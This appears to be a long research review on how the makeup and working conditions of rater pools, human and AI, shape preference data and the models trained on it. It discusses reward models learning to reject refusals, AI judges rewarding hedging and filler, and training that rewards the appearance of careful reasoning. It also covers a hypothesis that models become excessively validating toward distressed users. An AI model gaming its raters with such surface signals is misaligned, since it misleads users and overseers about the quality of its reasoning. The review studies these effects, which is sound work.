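| Tulu 3 | Structured, instructional answers (+27) | Short, minimal replies (−34) |

Across the datasets, raters often prefer direct answers that stay on the subject. They also often prefer structured formatting to paragraphs, so training on ratings from almost any of these pools would reward a model somewhat for explaining itself in lists.

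Raters' attitudes to uncertainty matter more for the honesty of explanations. HH-RLHF's raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from them to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even when it is warranted. PRISM's participants marked down both answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering and answers that asserted definite opinions.

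Because each dataset has its own list of features, Movva and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. An informal, expressive tone helped an answer on LMArena, but in PRISM it hurt more than any other feature on the list. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena and hurt in HH-RLHF. Raters on Reddit and LMArena often had opposite preferences to those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. The first two datasets rely on people who vote voluntarily and the other three on recruited raters, so a rater's role may matter as much here as age or nationality.

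### Questions, answers and instructions

It would be a mistake to put all of this down to the people. Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

$$P(\text{question}) \times P(\text{two answers} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{choice} \mid \text{question, answers})$$

Only the last concerns the raters' choices, and even that depends on their instructions. The datasets differ in all three.

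Rater pools differ most sharply on refusals, but this comparison is perhaps also the most confounded. A visitor to LMArena who asks for an erotic story presumably wants one and will vote against a model that declines. An HH-RLHF worker who asked for something similar may have been following Anthropic's instructions, and had to pick the more harmful reply. To train a harmless model on that choice, a developer has to treat the other reply as the better one, so the task itself produces much of the "preference" for refusing. If the two groups had swapped tasks, each might have rated much as the other did.

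Whatever caused the difference, training on the ratings passes it on to the model. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. When they reversed the votes on only the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2% with no clear loss on other subjects.

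The way developers generate answers also limits what raters can reward. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's came from a single model and differed more in subject matter. Kirk and colleagues also told PRISM's models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for headings or long worked explanations. PRISM's participants showed no strong preference for these features, but given the word limit, that is weak evidence that they didn't want them.

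The answers can make raters seem to hold views they don't. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, someone who wanted help building a website got advice about renewable-powered hosting, and someone who wanted an outfit for a formal event was told to rent one. The raters probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model might wrongly learn to penalize mentions of sustainability.

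### Differences between raters in one dataset

Comparing raters within a single dataset removes some of these problems, because the raters all had the same instructions and judged answers produced in the same way. Each rater in Community Alignment has an ID number, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate $\beta$ for each person and measure how much $\beta$ varied between raters.

Raters disagreed most about whether answers should use prose or lists. The average $\beta$ for prose was −0.37, but its standard deviation across raters was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. By this estimate, 18% of raters preferred paragraphs even though the pool strongly favoured lists. A standard reward model would favour lists for that minority too. Letting the model adjust this one preference for each rater improved its predictions of that rater's other choices by up to 1.1 percentage points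 on AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy, after 16 conversations, so the difference between raters is real but decides few of their choices.

Some preferences also varied with demographics. The preference for prose over lists differed by age, education and gender, and the preference for unstructured drafts over outlines or letter templates differed by country. The preference for concrete suggestions differed by education. This is the most direct evidence from these datasets that different groups of raters reward different styles of explanation. However, Movva and colleagues report only the statistical significance of the differences, not their direction or size, and in a large dataset even a trivial difference can be significant. The raters also wrote their own questions, so groups may differ over lists partly because they asked about different things.

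### The same items, different raters

The cleaner design has different people rate the same items. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues did this in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and the images AI models generated from them. They divided 637 raters into 30 groups by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected at least 20 ratings of how harmful each image was.

Rastogi and colleagues then simulated a developer hiring raters from only one group. They drew five ratings of an image from that group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether one set marked the image unsafe and the other safe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two sets disagreed at least half the time. Pools of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the remaining raters passed, so the choice of pool changed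 the verdict on about 5 or 6% of the 450 images in that category. The share is probably lower for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested whether a rater's culture helped to predict their ratings in eight safety datasets, including DIVE and PRISM. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, and their model also accounted for the item, the individual rater and the available demographics. Cultural zone helped to predict ratings in six of the eight datasets, but only four of those six gave the same items to raters from different countries. In PRISM, each participant rated their own conversation, and in the other dataset each culture rated its own set of images. In the four with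 shared items, adding cultural zones reduced the unexplained variation between raters by between 1.1% and 6.5%. In DIVE, whose raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, zones did not help to predict ratings once the model included demographics.

These effects are small. The statistical model measures whether people from one zone give higher harm scores overall. Such general strictness would cancel out in paired comparisons, as would the South Korean participants' higher trust. A second analysis comes closer to measuring differences in what people object to. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by how traditional or secular they are and how much they value self-expression over security. For about 10% of items in most datasets, a majority from exactly one quadrant probably considered the item unsafe. For example, a comment attacking the Roman Catholic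 Church offended all five raters from traditional countries and none of the eight from secular ones.

In the largest dataset, each of the four quadrants flagged items that no other quadrant flagged (126, 12, 289 and 58 items). If the only difference were that one quadrant was stricter than the rest, only that quadrant would have done so. Some of these items must be due to chance, since a quadrant needed only three ratings to count. Under a stricter threshold, the overall share of such items falls from 10% to about 3%.

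Together, the two studies show that changing only the raters can change the ratings. But they concern harmful images and offensive text, and people may disagree more about an insult to their religion than about whether an explanation should start with an example.

### AI judges

A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge also changes the rater pool. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had scored answers to questions about images. They compared preferred and rejected answers whose lengths differed by no more than 15%. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "suggesting" or "appears to be".

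The more careful answers may simply have been better. To test this, Liang and colleagues changed only the style of 96 answers from a small model. "It is empty" became "It appears to be empty", and each answer gained a formal opening and a sentence of filler. Three much newer judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, all gave the restyled versions higher average scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages of 2.1 to 2.4. The test can't separate the effect of the hedging from that of the padding. Hedging also isn't purely a matter of style, since "appears to be" makes a weaker claim, and a judge looking for false statements might reasonably be more lenient towards it.

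Liang and colleagues also built a scoring method that measures how closely an answer's content matches the image, and used it to label pairs from the same collection of answers. In these pairs, the preferred answers contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, so much of the preference for hedging came from GPT-4V's scores rather than the available answers. Training also passed this preference on to a small model, which used 2.3 times as many hedges after DPO on pairs labelled by AI judges, although the count isn't adjusted for any change in answer length.

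Human raters in HH-RLHF and LMArena, by contrast, tended to dislike uncertainty and cautious framing. Replacing them with an AI judge might therefore train models to sound less confident instead of more. The comparison is loose because much of what the human raters disliked was evasion, whereas "appears to be a dog" still answers the question.

An AI judge could in principle imitate a varied pool of raters if a developer told it whose views to represent. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Telling it the rater's age, gender and ethnicity raised the correlation between its scores and the group's from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict the verdicts of the cultural quadrants. On the largest dataset, none consistently did better than a program that always answered "unsafe". These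 were all small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better, but a developer would need human ratings from each group to find out.

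## The word "delve": rater dialect or rating conditions?

The best-known claim about raters changing how a model writes concerns the verb "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and 14.38 times per million in those from early 2024. When Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, write abstracts for papers from 2020, it used the word 183 times per million. Research summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that "delve" and similar words also became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release.

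On 7 April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians objected that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT existed. Nine days later Alex Hern wrote in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in Britain or the United States, and suggested that workers in Nigeria had passed the habit on to ChatGPT through the examples they supplied for its training. Others suspected that the workers' ratings were the cause. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) traces the dispute and argues that both Graham and Hern treated African English as a departure from proper English.

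Hern's explanation was a conjecture, and later checks have not supported it. In a large collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found "delve into" most often in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana did not rank near the top. Juzek and Ward searched a collection of Englishes from around the world and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. Neither check is conclusive. News articles are a poor guide to business emails, and Juzek and Ward's collection has only about a million words for most varieties, so a word that occurs once in a million may not turn up at all. Raters may also like a word that they seldom use themselves.

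The overused words also change from model to model. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but it used "underscores" 1,049 times per million, compared with 60 for GPT-3.5. A rater dialect that stayed the same could not explain this by itself. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have grown tired of "delve", though the difference could also come from the study's method.

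### Do raters like these words?

Juzek and Ward first tested whether 201 people in India preferred abstracts containing words that GPT-3.5 overuses. The model wrote two abstracts for each paper, one with at least three words from a list of 21 such words and one with none. Across 607 ratings, the participants showed no significant preference for either version, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Forcing the listed words into an abstract may also have made it worse.

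Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore had a model generate its own wording. They used two versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. The Base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version also had instruction and preference training. They had both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020.

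"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base's text to 51.4 in Instruct's. This 8,342% increase is so large partly because Base used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The pattern was still broad, with 28 of 32 words that other researchers had described as typical of AI also rising. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2 per million and "secondly" from 6.1 to 103.4. These two words matter more for explanations because they suggest an orderly argument whether or not one follows.

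This comparison cannot show which stage of training added the words. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible source, because they know of no evidence that the other differences between the two versions lead to overused words. But *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and found that they mostly agreed ("oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt). Where developers had released versions from several stages of training, the models moved most towards the shared answers when they learned to imitate example answers, and later stages changed little. Naming a tree is a very different task from writing an abstract, but "nuanced" could have entered Llama through examples too.

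To test the raters' part directly, Juzek and Ward gave each word $w$ a score based on how much its frequency $f$ had risen:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{1000} \times \left(100 \times \frac{f_{\text{Instruct}}(w) - f_{\text{Base}}(w)}{f_{\text{Base}}(w)}\right)$$

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, such as 8.3 for "nuanced" and 2.8 for "underscore". Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too short or too long. They also discarded any that contained the 21 most notorious words, because of the backlash against those words. They then paired each abstract's highest-scoring version with its lowest-scoring one and kept 30 pairs with large score gaps and matching lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. "Delve" was one of the 21 excluded words, so the best available test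 of the "delve" theory did not include the word itself.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, in parts of the Global South where English is an official language or widely spoken. They asked each person to judge 20 pairs of texts, mixed with checks on attention and language. They excluded 187 people, most of them for failing the attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. The remaining raters chose the text rich in these words 52.4% of the time. They chose it 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs.

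Juzek and Ward report that 52.4% differs significantly from an even split (p < 0.01). But their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Their regression accounts for repeated raters and pairs, but it tests whether 52.4% differs from zero instead of 50%, so it can't show a preference. Using the regression's standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The preference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

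### How far 52.4% could go

Even a preference this slight could change a model noticeably. Under the formula from the opening section, with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the odds of the word-rich text become

$$\left(\frac{0.524}{0.476}\right)^{10} \approx 2.6$$

so it would make up about 72% of outputs. A rater who chose it 11 times out of 21 would hardly notice having a preference at all.

"Nuanced" rose more than any other word, although the same formula predicts that training on these raters should have made it rarer. A 46.6% preference would reduce the texts containing it to about 20% of outputs. To produce an 84-fold rise at β = 0.1, raters would have to choose the text with "nuanced" about 61% of the time when two texts differed only in that word.

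Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to their participants, as "delve" had to the earlier group. People who rated answers before AI had made the word tiresome might have liked it more. The result could also be partly due to chance, because Juzek and Ward decided to separate these pairs only after seeing the data, and the pairs supplied only about a quarter of the ratings. Still, the experiment does not explain the largest increase on their list.

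### The missing second pool

The study's main limit is that nobody from elsewhere judged the same pairs. If people in Leeds or Ohio had also chosen the word-rich texts 52.4% of the time, the preference could not be attributed to African English.

Such a comparison would need to be large. Suppose one pool chooses the word-rich text 52.4% of the time and the other 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent ratings needed from each pool is

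$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.524 \times 0.476 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.524 - 0.5)^2} \approx 6{,}800$$

Real ratings are not independent, because each person judges many pairs. The standard error in Juzek and Ward's regression is about twice what independent ratings would have given, so their 4,039 ratings gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. At that rate, each pool would need about 27,000 ratings. Using many more than 30 pairs, and giving both pools the same ones, should reduce that number.

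The comparison would need fewer ratings if the other pool actively disliked the words. If that pool chose the word-rich text only 47.6% of the time, about 1,700 independent ratings from each pool would be enough. Such a dislike may be worth testing for, since Juzek and Ward note that most complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North.

The pools would also have to match in age. Almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so a preference for them might reflect raters' generation rather than their region. Comparing young Kenyans with middle-aged Americans could not separate these explanations. Juzek and Ward's participants were 30 on average, and raters in the industry also tend to be young.

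### Raters in a hurry

Juzek and Ward also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on who the raters are. A rater who has to choose quickly between two texts on an unfamiliar subject may look for signs of quality instead of checking the content. Words like "underscore" and "intricate" sound like careful writing, so the rater picks the text that has them. Juzek and Ward first suggested this in 2024, pointing out that AI companies often underpay raters and put them under time pressure.

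On this view, the raters' dialect doesn't matter, so a developer who moved the work from Nairobi to Ohio but kept the same quotas would get much the same model. Rating conditions would also matter more for explanations than a regional preference for certain verbs would. If "firstly" and "nuanced" get higher ratings because they suggest careful reasoning, training rewards the appearance of careful reasoning, which the model can produce whether or not it reasons carefully.

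The experiment cannot test this explanation either, because all the participants worked under the same conditions. Those conditions were also better than many raters get, with pay averaging the equivalent of $15 an hour. Juzek and Ward warned people who answered too fast, discarded ratings made in less than 40% of the minimum reading time, and removed people who repeatedly answered that fast. If haste causes the preference, they may have removed some of the people who would have shown it most clearly. But people who click at random don't prefer any word, so keeping them would have pulled the result towards 50%.

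If dialect is the cause, two pools of raters should differ even when they have the same amount of time. If haste is the cause, raters in either pool should choose the word-rich text more often when they have less time. Both could be true, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Haste can shape ratings only if a rating can record something other than a settled taste, and there is growing evidence that it can. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice that someone had swapped their preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two existing datasets for people who contradicted themselves.

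One was PRISM, whose participants scored answers in their own conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and answers that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and at different times scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100, which is hard to explain by any preference.

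In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. The typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than a third of the similar requests. Some of these requests did differ in harmfulness, but even when Ghafouri and colleagues judged two requests equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

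For the PluriHarms raters, Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

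A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely the ratings varied. The measure is rough because Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A careful rater should give very different scores to a question about preventing self-harm and a request for methods, which would worsen their ratio.

According to the paper's main text, removing the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but the results in its appendix suggest a smaller effect. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11 requests, or 7%. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Some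 verdicts would probably change with any random half of the raters, since five people can easily split differently on a close call.

Removing inconsistent raters would also raise the average harm rating. The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful by an average of 13 points, so a developer who kept only those raters would probably end up with a more cautious model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so it is unknown whether the resulting model would be better.

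### What demographics can't predict

Ghafouri and colleagues found no groups in PluriHarms that a developer could hire from to get steadier ratings. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion did not significantly predict a rater's inconsistency, and neither did psychological measures.

Their results suggest that demographics predicted little because raters differed little in overall steadiness. A rater who was steady about privacy could be erratic about self-harm. Of the variation left after accounting for these traits, only about 11% came from lasting differences between raters. About half came from differences between themes, and the rest from neither source alone. This also fits the idea that the quality of people's ratings depends more on what they are judging, and under what conditions, than on who they are. But the dataset contains no information about dialect, and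 Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary the raters' working conditions.

Groups of raters can be equally inconsistent and still have different preferences. In the opening section's example, group A chose the worked case 80% of the time and group B 30%. If coin tosses replaced a quarter of each group's choices, group A would choose the worked case 72.5% of the time and group B 35%. Knowing a rater's group would not help predict how often that rater tossed a coin, but the two groups would still push a model in opposite directions.

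PluriHarms provides a real example. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to consider the requests less harmful, while people with more experience of online abuse considered them more harmful. Education, gender and politics therefore helped to predict people's ratings, even though they could not predict how inconsistent the same people were. Rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. But the preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment was also small, and a small preference may be enough to shape a model during training.

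### When raters share the same conditions

Coin tosses tend to cancel out as a developer collects more ratings. A pressure that pushes many raters the same way does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose checking for pressures of this kind. By a rater's state they mean the person's emotions, attention and self-control while working, which can change with the working conditions. If a share $f$ of ratings comes from people in an altered state, and that state raises their chance of choosing an answer by $\delta$, the pool's overall preference becomes

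$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the preference without the altered state. More ratings give a more precise estimate of this average but do not remove the shift.

Under their framework, haste could produce Juzek and Ward's result. Suppose hurried raters choose the word-rich text 65% of the time and everyone else has no preference. If hurried raters give 16% of the ratings, the pool chooses the word-rich text 50% + 0.16 × 15% = 52.4% of the time. This matches the result exactly without any role for dialect. The same figure would also arise if every rater slightly preferred the words.

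Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a set of instructions may also make similar mistakes, so a large pool can contain less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in teams of 200, each giving one rating. If the correlation between ratings within a team is 0.1, the pool provides as much information as about 48 independent raters. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among real preference raters.

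Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on distress. They suspect that people who spend long periods reading about abuse or suicide come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and strong validation. One of their five predictions is that this preference grows as raters see more disturbing material. Another is that the resulting models become especially validating when users are in distress but stay close to normal on neutral questions. Outsiders can test the prediction about models, but only companies have the records needed to test the one about raters. So far, the evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who review harmful posts, and there is no direct evidence that preference raters' judgements change in this way.

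The same kind of audit could test the effect of haste. A company that keeps rater IDs and timestamps could check whether raters choose the word-rich answer more often when they decide quickly or near the end of a long session. Comparing each rater only with themselves would hold dialect constant. The company would still have to account for question difficulty, since people may decide faster on easy questions.

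Comparing existing ratings by country would be less informative. AI companies often hire raters through a few outside firms, and each firm's workers may be mostly in one region and follow the same rules and schedules. If ratings from Kenya and the United States differed, the cause could be the raters' English or their firms' quotas.

An experiment could separate dialect from rating conditions by giving half of each pool a strict time limit and the other half none. About 13,600 independent ratings, divided equally among the four groups, would be enough to detect a 2.4-point effect of either region or haste. Finding out whether haste affects one region's raters 2.4 points more than the other's would take about four times as many.

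## Models trained on the ratings of one group

A difference between groups' ratings, whether it comes from dialect, culture or haste, reaches users only if training passes it on to a model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens by training separate copies of the same models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black raters. The resulting models differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Some decisions about how to process the ratings had a larger effect than the choice of raters.

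### From scale ratings to training pairs

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers, drawn at random from a set of 1,761, on five scales: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. That makes 27,375 ratings, about three per answer on each scale. All the questions were about gender, and some were hostile, such as one about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a small model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. The raters therefore saw a much wider range of answers than a commercial chatbot would give.

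DPO needs choices between two answers, so Ali and colleagues converted the ratings on five-point scales into pairs. In each pair, they treated the answer with the better rating on the scale in question as accepted and the other as rejected. If one answer scores 5 for toxicity and another scores 3, the model learns to prefer the second.

How harshly a group rates overall doesn't affect paired comparisons, because the harshness applies equally to both answers. Models trained on different groups' ratings will differ only if the groups rank some answers differently or one group ranks them more consistently.

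For each comparison between two groups, Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven open models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from both. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions that refuse very little, so training could change them a lot. GPT-4o-mini then gave each of the copies' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness.

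### Small differences between the models

For each pair of groups, the table shows the gap between their ratings and the gap between the models trained on those ratings. The model gaps are averages over the seven models.

| Groups | Scale | Gap in ratings | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 0.82 times women's | Women's model 0.035 less toxic |
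| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds were 1.27 times liberals' | Liberals' model 0.049 more aware |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | Black raters' odds were 1.44 times White raters' | White raters' model 0.046 more aware |

Ali and colleagues describe the first rating gap as men finding answers "18% less toxic", but the 18% refers to odds. If a woman had an even chance of calling an answer toxic, a man who was similar in other respects would have a 45% chance. (The abstract also gives 27.9% as the political gap in emotional awareness, but that figure belongs to the sensitivity scale.)

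Country made no significant difference on any of the five scales, so this study does not support the idea that American and German raters would train different models. Seven of the 70 demographic comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level, where three or four would be expected by chance. A strict correction for that many tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0007, and neither the gender gap in toxicity (p = 0.002) nor the political gap in emotional awareness (p = 0.010) would remain significant.

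The gender gap may also depend on the subject. In the rating data that *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examined, women's average rating of offensiveness was only 0.003 above the average for all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Women may have judged the answers in Ali and colleagues' study more harshly because many of those answers were about women.

Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the more critical group's ratings scored better. The critical raters' general severity probably doesn't explain this, because converting the ratings into pairs should have removed its effect.

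Another possible explanation is that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters would, so a model that learned what Black raters value would lose marks for it. Ali and colleagues checked the judge against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but that doesn't show whether it scored every group's model equally fairly. Asking Black and White participants to compare the two models' answers would have been more informative. The results show that the models differ, but not that either group got a model it would prefer.

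The two copies in a comparison may also have learned from different answers. The study's 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If answers were assigned at random, these ratings would cover only about a third of the 1,761 answers. The same number of ratings from White participants would also cover about a third, but only about a tenth of all the answers would be in both sets. Unless Ali and colleagues matched the sets, which they don't mention doing, some of the gap between the copies could come from the answers instead of the raters.

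Such accidents are no more likely to favour one group than the other, but they would affect all seven models, because the models were trained on the same two sets. Consistent results across the models are therefore less reassuring than consistent results from seven separate experiments would be. A simple check would be to train two copies of a model on random halves of the White raters' data and measure how much they differed. Ali and colleagues list no such pair among their trained versions.

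### Disagreement within each group

Phrases like "what women prefer" suggest that the members of a group mostly agree. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that would result if their ratings were shuffled at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

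Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they rate at random. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. Members of the same group therefore disagreed 56% to 67% as much as they would have by chance.

The higher figure for Black raters probably means little. Agreement can be measured only on answers that at least two members of a group rated, and if answers were assigned at random, at least two Black raters would have rated only about 100 of them. Ali and colleagues also don't report alphas for emotional awareness, the scale they used to compare political and ethnic groups.

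The gap between women's and men's ratings looks small compared with the disagreement within each group. The odds ratio in the table implies that if a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man rated the same answer on a scale fine enough to prevent ties, the woman would rate it as more toxic at most about 53% of the time. Knowing a rater's gender therefore barely helps predict how that person will rate a particular answer.

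The average can still affect a model, because training combines thousands of ratings and individual quirks partly cancel out. But the model then learns the raters' overall tendency, which many of them don't share. If a developer trained a "women's model" for women, a large share of them would get a model fitted to other women's judgements. Similarly, a model trained on Community Alignment's ratings would give lists to the minority who preferred paragraphs.

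### Majority votes and averages

Raters gave different scores to the same answer in about 85% of cases, so a developer has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Ali and colleagues compared five ways to do this, using toxicity ratings from the whole pool of raters. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| What the developer keeps | Change in toxicity |
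|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, a difference of 0.084, which is more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Replacing the five-point scale with a yes or no weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198. On a combined set of toxicity and emotional awareness ratings, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a question relative to one another, reduced it by only 0.020.

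Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Their results suggest a more mundane explanation. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves one rating per answer and so hides disagreement as much as majority voting does.

Majority voting may have failed because there was often no majority. If three raters score an answer 2, 3 and 5, no score is the most common, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. Two raters who disagree always tie. Majority voting therefore often meant picking one rater's score at random, which would explain why majority voting and random selection gave such similar results. Averaging 2, 3 and 5 gives 3.3, which uses all three scores. The poor result for unanimous answers may be due to too little data, since only about 260 answers would have qualified.

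Majority voting would produce far fewer ties, and might do much better, with ten raters per answer or a choice between only two options. Ali and colleagues also compared the methods only on the whole pool, so their experiment can't show whether majority voting widens the gap between groups, as the arithmetic in the opening section predicts. A developer who wanted a model to reflect the range of its raters' views, rather than to reduce toxicity, would need a measure other than toxicity.

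### More than one acceptable answer

Raters who choose different answers may still find both acceptable. Forcing them to pick one creates a winner even when two explanations are equally good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Malaysia, where ethnic, religious and regional diversity gives people different starting points for the same question. Their example is the year of the country's independence, which can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A developer who keeps only the more popular answer teaches the model that the other is worse.

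Twenty Malaysians took part. For each of 107 questions drawn from topics in Malaysian online discussions, three of them read three AI answers and marked each one as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They could accept all three or none. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one. For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters, so keeping only one answer would have discarded an answer that most raters found acceptable.

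Some of the discarded answers offered a different kind of explanation. For a question about a village proverb, all three raters accepted an answer that gave practical advice about the local culture, and two also accepted one that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. For a question about the use of Malay in a private company, all three accepted a businesslike answer, and two also accepted one about national identity and language. The raters' written reasons suggest that they saw merit in these alternatives.

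The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose they had decided by tossing a coin that came up "acceptable" 65% of the time. An answer would then win over at least two of three raters with probability

$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.72$$

and at least two of the three answers to a question would do so with probability

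$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

If participants accepted answers at random, the pattern would therefore appear in about 80% of questions, almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found. This doesn't mean their participants answered at random, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether they held several shared points of view or were generally willing to accept answers.

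Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner for each question makes answer A look dominant. A won 57 questions, B won 36 and C won 14, although B was accepted slightly more often overall (220 times, against 212 for A and 193 for C). But 44 of the questions had no single most accepted answer, so the number of wins depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties. A rule that took the first answer on the list would favour A in this way.

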